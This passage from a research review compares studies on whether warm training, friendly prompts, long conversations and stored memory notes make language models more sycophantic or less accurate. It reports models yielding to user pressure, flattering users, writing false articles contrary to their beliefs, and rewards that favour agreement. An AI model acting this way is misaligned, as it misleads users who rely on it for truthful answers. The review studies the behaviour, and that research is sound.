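Both results could be correct if the accuracy lost through further training depends on the amount of training. If each conversation counts as one example, Ibrahim and colleagues' open models had received about 200 updates (1,617 × 2 / 16) when tested. Shi and colleagues' models had received about 500 (15,870 / 32), at twice the learning rate.

In other studies, the loss from fine-tuning varies widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability scores by 33.2 points on average, while the neutral control in Sahoo's study lost 1.7 points. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that a model can learn a new task with little or no loss under suitable settings, but that a high learning rate causes severe losses.

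The content of the training data also affects accuracy. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested models on facts left out of the training. Accuracy was 78.0% after training that included unfamiliar facts and 95.8% after training on familiar facts only. Conversations with ChatGPT probably contain many facts that a small model doesn't know, and changing their tone wouldn't remove those facts.

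The no-tone result therefore shows that ShareGPT conversations can damage 8-billion-parameter models under Shi and colleagues' settings, but not that the conversations caused the losses in the larger models, which had less training.

### Different ways of asking and marking

Shi and colleagues mostly used formats that leave little room for conversation, including two options for TruthfulQA (the other study used free text), a choice of letters for MedQA and exact matching for TriviaQA. A model that answers with one letter can't soften a correction or suggest that a myth might be true, so these tests could miss the kind of error in the Hitler example. Exact matching can also mark a correct but chatty answer as wrong.

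The prompt format can change scores more than any of the training did. Llama-3.1-8B solved 77% of GSM8K problems in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests and 39% in Shi and colleagues', where the prompt asked for a direct answer in a fixed layout. Part of the change on GSM8K after training may reflect how well each version handled that layout. The later paper also gives two MedQA scores for the untrained Llama, 59% in its training results and 55% in its prompt results, so changes of a few points on MedQA mean little.

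The two sycophancy tests measure mostly different things. Shi and colleagues asked opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, and counted a model as sycophantic if it chose the user's stated view. The original Llama did so 96% of the time, which left almost no room for warm training to make it worse. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a warm model accepts factual errors more readily, so Ibrahim and colleagues' finding on false beliefs still lacks a no-tone control.

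### Training data that resembles the tests

Shi and colleagues then built a training set of 4,803 examples that were more similar to the tests. It included questions from GSM8K and MedQA, safety questions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and the other in a tone that suited each source.

Most of the losses disappeared. The warm models lost 0.6 points on average over the three shared question sets, compared with 5.9 after warm training on ShareGPT. The adaptive models lost 1.9 points. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that mismatch, not warmth, caused the earlier losses.

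The result is less decisive because each model got only about 150 updates on the new training set, instead of 500, and less training usually does less damage. Scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA also held up even though the set contained no questions from either, so a match in subject matter can't fully explain the scores.

The models also gained less warmth from the new data than from ShareGPT. On CounselBench, which scores replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, warm training on ShareGPT raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. With the new data, their scores rose by 0.14 and 0.09, and Qwen3's fell by 0.39. Other measures of empathy showed clearer gains, but the factual losses may have been small partly because the models gained little warmth.

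### The remaining losses in honesty

One large loss remained on MASK, the collection behind the Disinfo questions, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In Shi and colleagues' version, a model might be asked to write a persuasive article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. It fails if it argues this despite its belief that the landing happened. The table gives the share of 125 prompts on which each model stayed honest after training on the new data.

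| Model | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Sampling error could explain Qwen3's drop of 11 prompts, but not Llama's drop of 23 points, or about 29 prompts. The same training left TriviaQA and TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged, so the warm models had evidently lost little knowledge. They had become more likely to write what the user asked for, which is closer to sycophancy than to a lack of knowledge.

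These losses count against the paper's statement that warmth "is not the root cause". They don't prove that it is, because this experiment lacked a no-tone version, the control that Shi and colleagues found missing from the earlier study. They did include one with the ShareGPT data, and there the warm models were more honest than the no-tone models in all three cases.

The adaptive models were more honest than the warm ones in all six comparisons across the two training sets, by 16 points on average. Training on a uniformly warm tone therefore seems to make models less honest than training on a tone that suits the request. The adaptive replies also included firm corrections, so the benefit may come from practice at correcting people as well as from less warmth.

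A smaller experiment also suggests that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that rewarded empathetic replies. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores didn't change. They trained the model only once and didn't train a comparison version with a neutral reward.

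### Warmth from a system prompt

A system prompt can make a model warmer without changing the model itself, so forgetting and mismatched training data can't explain any loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o to reply like the user's closest friend. They describe the losses as smaller and less consistent than those after training, reaching 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated a false belief.

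The averages over the four question sets differ more by model. In the 2025 version, the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy in all 18 conditions, by 1.6 to 11.8 points. It raised Llama-70B's accuracy in 15 of the 18, including by 4.4 points on plain questions. These Llama-70B results don't support the view that warmth generally lowers accuracy.

Shi and colleagues tested the same friend prompt and seven alternative prompts on two other models. The table compares the friend prompt with one for concise, unemotional answers and one that puts accuracy first but allows warmth where appropriate. Medical-o1 is a set of open-ended medical questions.

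| Model and test | Concise | Close friend | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 91.5% | 84.6% | 88.6% |
| Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 74.3% | 57.9% | 79.9% |
| Llama-8B, MedQA | 55.0% | 42.6% | 58.6% |
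| Llama-8B, Medical-o1 | 43.4% | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 39.0% | 64.6% | 45.3% |

The friend prompt lowered Llama-8B's score by 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA, and halved it on Medical-o1. These losses, reported in the paper that defends warmth, are among the largest in either study. Llama's Medical-o1 score also fell as prompts became more empathetic, from 43.9% with a friendly prompt to 39.6% with a caring one and 33.7% with one that made emotional connection the top priority.

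The same friend prompt raised Llama's GSM8K score by 26 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that its detailed instructions helped structure the model's reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the concise prompt had made Llama less likely to write out its steps. Under both explanations, the two prompts differed in more than warmth.

The accuracy-first prompt avoided most of the losses, but such prompts can make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them more likely to withhold support that the user's situation warranted.

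### Factual questions in emotional messages

EMOFACT, also by Shi and colleagues, adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after a question. They wrote eight such versions of each of 1,664 questions from ten sets, then tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the ones trained on the new data. The table shows the change in points compared with the same questions without the added sentence.

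| Test | Llama: original | Llama: warm | Llama: adaptive | DeepSeek: original | DeepSeek: warm | DeepSeek: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −4 | −5 | −3 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 0 | +4 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| MedQA | +4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| Medical-o1 | −14 | −4 | −4 | −6 | −5 | +3 |
| MASK | +11 | +9 | +24 | +9 | +9 | +5 |

Warm training made factual accuracy only slightly more sensitive to emotion. On the first three sets, emotion changed the warm Llama's accuracy by an average of 2 points more than the original's, and the warm and original DeepSeek models lost the same amount as each other. This doesn't contradict the 11.9-point gap for sad users, because these warm models had gained less warmth and had lost almost no accuracy from the training itself.

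Emotional wording improved honesty on MASK in all six cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that it makes models more careful. But the original Llama sometimes answered emotional medical questions by recommending crisis support, and it scored only 17% on Medical-o1 when the emotional sentence came last. A model that responds to the emotion instead of the request would get the medical question wrong, but it would also avoid writing the false article, which seems to count as honest on MASK.

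### Friendliness or validation?

The dispute is partly about what the warm models learned. Ibrahim and colleagues count validating language as a sign of warmth, and their instructions asked for it. A model trained to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. Training it to use friendly greetings or an informal style might not have the same effect.

Research on agreeable roles has the same problem. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measures how a role's agreeableness relates to sycophancy in 13 models, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a correlation as high as 0.87. Agreeableness includes both kindness and a dislike of conflict, so the correlation doesn't show that kindness causes the sycophancy.

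Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, offers a way to separate the two without training. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B toward warmth. Its warmth score rose from 61.5 to 66.0, while its sycophancy score barely changed, from 85.0 to 84.5. This is only weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because the rise in warmth was small and sycophancy was already high.

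Steering the model away from sycophancy had a larger side effect, cutthe warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5 while lowering the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0. When the researchers also steered the model toward warmth, using a method designed to separate the two traits, warmth recovered to 43.0 and sycophancy rose only to 51.5. The traits overlap only partly in this model.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

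The missing test would compare a warm rewrite with a neutral rewrite of the same replies, both made by the same program.

1. Rewrite each reply in a neutral, a warm and a cold style, with the same facts and about the same length. Do this for the ShareGPT conversations and for an equally large set that resembles the test questions.
2. Train several copies of each model on each version, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Include Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, plus some current models.
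3. Have people confirm that the warm models sound equally warm after both kinds of training data.
4. Ask every model the same questions in free text and as multiple choice, with and without sadness and a false belief.

If mismatch is the only cause, the neutral and warm models will lose the same amount of accuracy after training on ShareGPT, and neither will lose much after training on the matched data. If warmth itself reduces accuracy, the warm models will score lower than the neutral ones after training on either dataset.

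About 1,700 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two models, if one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions. The repeated training runs are needed because two copies trained on the same data can also differ by chance. A fourth style that is friendly but doesn't affirm what the user says would show whether the harm comes from the friendliness or the affirmation.

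## Agreement with the user over a long conversation

In tests on models from 2025 and 2026, language models agreed with users more when the user kept pressing them or when the model had stored notes about the user's beliefs. Some models also agreed more after a long stretch of unrelated conversation. None of these tests shows that friendliness alone makes a model less truthful.

A friendly sentence before a factual question gives the model no opinion to agree with. Over a long conversation, though, the user may mention their beliefs, their plans and how they see themselves, and may ask again after an unwelcome answer. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so an early concession becomes part of the input for later replies. If people tell more to a model they treat as a friend, rapport could affect truthfulness indirectly by giving the model more to agree with.

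### How training can reward agreement

Developers train chat models partly by having people or programs rate the models' replies, then making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If raters sometimes prefer agreement to a correction, the model learns to agree. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* summarizes the best-known evidence for this, from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. They found that five leading assistants of the time were consistently sycophantic in free-form writing tasks, and attributed this to raters' preference for agreeable replies.

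Developers usually combine several ratings, so the balance between them matters. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief. The main rating, which covers correctness, gives a correction 0.8 and an agreeing reply 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user feedback, then

reward = (1 − w) × main rating + w × user feedback

When w is 0.2, the correction scores 0.74 and agreement scores 0.66. When w is 0.4, the correction scores 0.68 and agreement scores 0.72, so training now favours agreement even though neither reply has changed. The two scores are equal at w = 1/3.

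### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no weights or test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

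Results on OpenAI's usual tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model. A model can evidently become noticeably more sycophantic without failing the tests its developer uses for mathematics, coding and chat.

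OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a reply seemed when the user read it, possibly before they could find out whether it was right.

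### Changing agreement inside the model

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tests whether changing the character of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B, by steering their internal activity, also changes how often they agree with the user. A user stated an opinion on one of 300 philosophy questions, and the model chose between two answers. Without steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

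The researchers steered both models toward a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, using directions that another team had extracted for general role-play. For comparison, they built a direction specifically from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They measured agreement as

log p(user's answer) − log p(other answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. On average, the three critical characters lowered this measure by 68% as much as the purpose-built direction on Gemma, and by 98% as much on Qwen. The effect on Gemma's actual choices was modest. Steering toward the skeptic cut its agreement by 9.6 percentage points, and the purpose-built direction cut it by 8.9.

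On Qwen, part of the effect may come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Ten random directions of the same strength lowered the measure by 0.76 on average, and the critical characters lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more.

If an agreeable character causes agreement, steering a model toward a peacekeeper, pacifist or collaborator should make it agree more. On Gemma, the average change was close to zero. Only the collaborator had a significant effect in more than one of the three test runs, and that effect was small. Qwen's results are weak evidence either way, because the model already agreed very often and one of the characters made it repeat itself endlessly.

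Philosophy questions don't have agreed answers, so the main test measures agreement rather than accuracy. In a check on 16 true and false factual claims, Qwen gave the correct fact every time, both without steering and when steered toward the skeptic or the judge. The check therefore found no harm from steering, but it couldn't have shown an improvement.

Reducing sycophancy this way may not make a model more accurate, because it can also make the model less capable. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes models that became more sycophantic after training on data such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. Steering them away from sycophancy afterwards reversed the change but made them less capable.

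### Agreeable characters

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, from April 2026, tests the same idea with written characters. The researchers assigned 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, to 13 models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire on how trusting, altruistic, cooperative and sympathetic each character was. It then replied in character to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. A program scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

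In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more. But in all nine, the characters on average agreed less than the same model did with no character. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and agreement | Agreement with no character | Average agreement in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
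| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Almost all of Llama's characters agreed with the user less than the ordinary assistant did, so the strong correlation for Llama describes only differences among the characters. Giving Llama a kind character may produce more agreement than giving it a hostile one, but probably not more than giving it no character. The scoring program relied on keywords and patterns, so it may have missed agreement that a character expressed in an unusual style.

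The abstract gives an effect of up to 2.33 standard deviations between the more and less agreeable characters, but the largest effect in the results is 1.28. The messages were requests for opinions, so the study doesn't show that agreeable characters make more factual mistakes.

### Five messages of pressure

Testing whether a model will hold its position when the user objects takes more than one message. *FIGS*, from September 2026, uses 500 scenarios in which one language model plays a user and sends five messages to the model being tested, which replies to each. The simulated user follows a plan but reacts to those replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the model to help justify manipulated test data.

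The researchers scored yielding and coldness separately. In 390 scenarios, they tested whether the model gave way or flattered the user without good reason. In the other 110, they tested whether it acknowledged what the user had shared, without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices. A judge model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored each conversation from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 counted as a failure.

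One of the researchers' examples shows why the scores need to be separate. A frustrated team lead says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and asks for a draft complaint. The model might acknowledge the frustration but repeat the accusation as fact. It might instead point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent but ignore the frustration, and a test that measured only sycophancy would pass that reply.

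With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models gave in in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios, and five did so in about half or more. Seven of the models were rarely cold, failing to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices in at most 5.5% of the 110 scenarios, while Grok failed in 26.4%.

Models most often yielded by abandoning a sound position when the user insisted, showed distress or appealed to status without giving new evidence. They did this in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. If failures were equally likely in every reply, 80% would come after the first, so models yielded more as the conversation went on. But the pressure also grew with each message, so length alone may not explain the increase.

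The scenarios are harder than everyday conversations. The researchers wrote two versions of each, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept the version it failed. The failure rates are therefore better for comparing prompts than for estimating how often models yield in ordinary use. The selection may also make DeepSeek look worse than the other seven models tested.

### Why putting accuracy first made replies colder

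When the researchers used a system prompt that put accuracy first, every model yielded much less. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. Kimi K3 kept the highest rate, at 22.3%. Most of the remaining failures were mild. No model refused to change its view under either prompt when the user gave good evidence, so the models hadn't simply become stubborn.

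But all eight models became colder. The table shows how often five of them failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices in the 110 scenarios. The increase in these failures was statistically significant for all five.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
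| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

The wording of the prompt explains part of this, because it specified a neutral style and included no instruction to respond to what users shared about themselves. Models more often failed to mention a user's worry, or misrepresented what the user had said about it.

The neutral style can't be the whole explanation. On 200 of the scenarios, a three-sentence accuracy prompt made three of four models colder, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder. Allowing warmth may not prevent this if the rest of the prompt focuses on the facts.

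The researchers then wrote a third prompt and tested it on four models. It kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but added instructions to show warmth in proportion to the situation and to recognize what the user had shared.

| Model | Yielded with ordinary prompt | Yielded with balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
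| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

With the balanced prompt, no model was cold in more than two of the 110 scenarios. A model can therefore become more truthful under pressure without becoming colder. Some conflict between truthfulness and warmth remained, because the accuracy-first prompt reduced yielding by a further 5 to 18 points. For Gemini, switching from the balanced prompt to the accuracy-first one prevented about 68 failures in the 390 sycophancy scenarios but added about 45 in the other 110.

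The researchers adjusted the balanced prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Agreement between the judge model and human raters was only moderate to good, about the same as agreement among the raters themselves. FIGS mostly tests judgement and advice rather than facts with an answer key. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology.

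### Length and personal history

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone matters by comparing real conversations with long ones that had nothing to do with the user. For the real conversations, 38 students in the United States used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each.

They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no earlier conversation, after a student's real conversation, after unrelated conversations of matching length, or with a profile summarizing the student. The table shows the change in the share of sycophantic replies, in percentage points.

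| Model | Share with no history | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversation | Student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

Unrelated conversations raised GPT-4.1 Mini's and Gemini's agreement rates almost as much as the students' own conversations did, so most of the increase may come from length rather than personal content. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced nonsense after many of the long conversations, and Jain and colleagues excluded those cases.

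Profiles had a much larger effect on some models, and length can't explain it because a profile is a summary. Claude Sonnet 4 became 33 points more sycophantic with a profile but only 2 points more with the full conversation. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the information about the student. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, did not change significantly with either a profile or a student's conversation.

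When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political topics, a student's conversation brought the explanations closer to the student's own views when the model could infer those views accurately, but not on average.

The study didn't compare friendly conversations with businesslike ones, so it can't separate rapport from the other effects of a shared history. It also tested advice rather than factual accuracy.

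### What stored memories keep

Many chat services now carry information from one conversation to the next, typically by saving short notes about the user and adding them to later prompts. OpenAI says that user memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on questions with accepted answers. The science set had 398 questions from GPQA Diamond and the medical parts of MMLU, and the moral set had 200 dilemmas on which most people agree. The researchers generated conversations of up to four messages on each side, in which a user expressed a misconception about a question. They later asked five models the question, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The models were given either no conversation, the full conversation, or notes from one of three commercial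 memory systems.

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Science accuracy | Moral accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |

The full conversation didn't lower GPT-5.2's accuracy on science, and the notes lowered it by only about 2 points. On moral questions, the notes hurt its performance far more than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the extraction of notes, which can keep the user's mistaken belief and discard the assistant's correction. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes from each moral conversation, about 47 tokens in total. A model may also treat a note about someone's moral views as a preference to respect, which is less likely with a note about chemistry.

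In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher failure rates. They gave 18 models notes about a user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise, followed by a neutral question that called for an objective answer. They then used a judge model to assess whether the notes had improperly influenced the reply. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2.

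These figures overstate the risk in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also tried each combination three times and counted it as a failure if any reply failed. GPT-5.2's 59% could therefore correspond to a single-reply failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%. Still, turning memory off substantially reduced failures, so the notes did contribute.

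Pulipaka and colleagues also placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations, some related to the question and some not. Failure rates stayed close to those for a single message. Many were already so high that they could hardly rise, but the researchers found no sign that a longer conversation causes many more failures once the notes are there.

Removing notes can also cause failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only notes that closely matched the question, the strictest setting cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures on questions that needed a stored fact from 20% to 97%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a system ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory when it should.

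### Support, correction and the user's own reaction

Bensal and colleagues came closest to testing friendliness by varying how the assistant had behaved in the earlier conversation. With Zep's notes, 24.8% of correct moral answers changed to match the user's misconception after a supportive assistant, compared with 15.7% after a critical one. The share also fell with MemOS, from 43.7% to 31.0%, but barely changed with Mem0, from 43.7% to 42.1%.

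The critical assistant differed in substance as well as tone, because it challenged the misconception. The comparison therefore shows that a correction can improve later answers if the memory system keeps it, but it does not show that a friendly tone does harm. To test tone alone, both assistants would have to give the same correction, one warmly and one neutrally.

The user's reaction affected the answers more than the assistant's manner did. When the user accepted the critical assistant's correction, the share of moral answers that changed to match the original misconception fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. When the user's stored belief was right, memory led the model to correct 72 to 87% of the moral answers and 38 to 43% of the science answers that it had got wrong without memory.

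## Whether people's impressions of reliability match accuracy

People are often poor judges of whether a model's answer is right. In experiments with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, people tended to rate a model lower when it disagreed with them, trust confident and longer answers more, and miss many mistakes. None of these experiments had people treat a model warmly or coldly and then checked their impressions against an answer key, so they test only indirectly whether a model is more reliable when people are kind to it.

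### What people say about warm conversations

Users who notice sharper answers after asking politely are "not imagining it", according to Talk Android's *Be kind to ChatGPT it may just surprise you in return*. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, an interviewee named Bos suggests that polite prompts may lead a model to draw on training text from more courteous, and so probably more credible, parts of the internet.

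*Thanks, ChatGPT*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post for mediators, assumes that machines "respond better to kind communication". It relies on research from Microsoft, Beijing Normal University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which appears to be the EmotionPrompt study. The headline gains in that study came from picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing the scores.

In TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT*, company founder Scott Valdez says that "polite phrasing often leads to richer prompts", and that these get better replies. Another interviewee, Chatterjee, says that tone influences trust even when accuracy stays the same.

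### Five explanations

A user's impression that warm conversations are more reliable could have at least five causes. They can operate together, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Does accuracy rise? | What should remove the impression |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are better | Yes | Nothing, since an answer key would confirm it |
| The model agrees more | No | Asking about things on which the user has no opinion |
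| The wording is more confident | No | Rewriting all the answers to sound equally sure |
| Friendly users supply more context | Yes | Putting the same details in a curt message |
| Errors go unnoticed | No | Telling the user which answers were wrong |

The last explanation can make a model look more reliable while it becomes less accurate. If e is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of those errors that the user notices, then

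apparent reliability = 1 − e × d

If a model gets 20% of answers wrong and the user notices half of the errors, the model seems 90% reliable. If a warmer version gets 25% wrong but the user notices only a fifth of the errors, it seems 95% reliable.

Most of the experiments below changed the model's behavior, not the user's. Their results can explain the users' claims only if friendly users get more agreeable, more confident or warmer replies.

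### Do people like agreement or dislike being contradicted?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and describes three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint with the same title, also by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes two experiments with 1,604 people.

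In the first of these, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined being the person who had described it, and read a reply that either took that person's side or found them in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. A system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

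People trusted the sycophantic model more. After the live conversations, they rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the model 0.43 points higher for capability and reliability on a scale from 0 to 7. They were also more willing to use it again. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other model, so many of them evidently didn't recognize its answers as one-sided.

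The first experiment also compared a friendly style with a machine-like one. Friendliness didn't change how much people thought they were in the right, but it raised their trust in the model's integrity. That increase largely disappeared when the model also took the person's side.

The study compared a model that sided with the user to one that sided against them. The difference in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism as much as their liking for agreement. Separating the two effects requires a third model that is not instructed to do either.

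*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no persona, an objective persona that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic persona and a strongly sycophantic one. All four answered ordinary MMLU-Pro questions, as well as TruthfulQA questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions.

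| Version | MMLU-Pro accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy after pressure | Discussions that left the user less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

The objective version, which stood firm, was the least popular. On five-point scales, people rated it 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.26 for the baseline, and 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline for trust, respect or satisfaction.

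The baseline model may already have been agreeable enough. On a set of questions about language research, it chose the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a model that ignored that view. The study also had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences.

The participants rated conversations about policy, where no answer was right or wrong, and never saw the TruthfulQA questions. Their ratings therefore couldn't reflect factual accuracy, although the paper's title suggests that people preferred the less accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this limitation, and also that their personas differed in tone as well as in agreement. The objective version may have seemed cold, as accuracy-first prompts did in FIGS.

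In a second study, 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. A language model that wasn't told which version had given the feedback graded the final emails as about equally good. The writers' ability may have mattered more than the assistant's candour in a task this simple.

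### From personal conflicts to facts

The experiments on personal conflicts show that agreement can raise trust, but there is no answer key for who was right. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Reddit readers had judged the conflicts. In the live conversations, only the user knew what had happened, and the user had a personal interest in the verdict.

The result probably applies best to factual questions on which people already hold a belief they are somewhat attached to, such as one about a diet they follow or a conspiracy theory they find convincing. It should matter less for questions like the capital of Australia, where most people have no stake in the answer. Users may also learn later that a factual answer was bad, for instance when a dosage turns out to be wrong or a recipe fails, but they may never get such evidence about a flattering account of a quarrel.

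*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. This is some evidence that people can trust worse advice more, although extroversion is not the same as agreement.

### When flattery gives the agreement away

People don't always trust a model more when it agrees with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o. The model either adapted to the user's opinion or kept giving both sides, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral in tone. People then rated on a seven-point scale how authentic the model seemed.

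| Tone | Gave both sides | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the complimentary model seem less authentic and the neutral model seem more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people suspect a motive when praise and agreement come together, whereas agreement in a neutral tone seems like an independent judgement. They estimate that these changes in perceived authenticity then lowered or raised trust.

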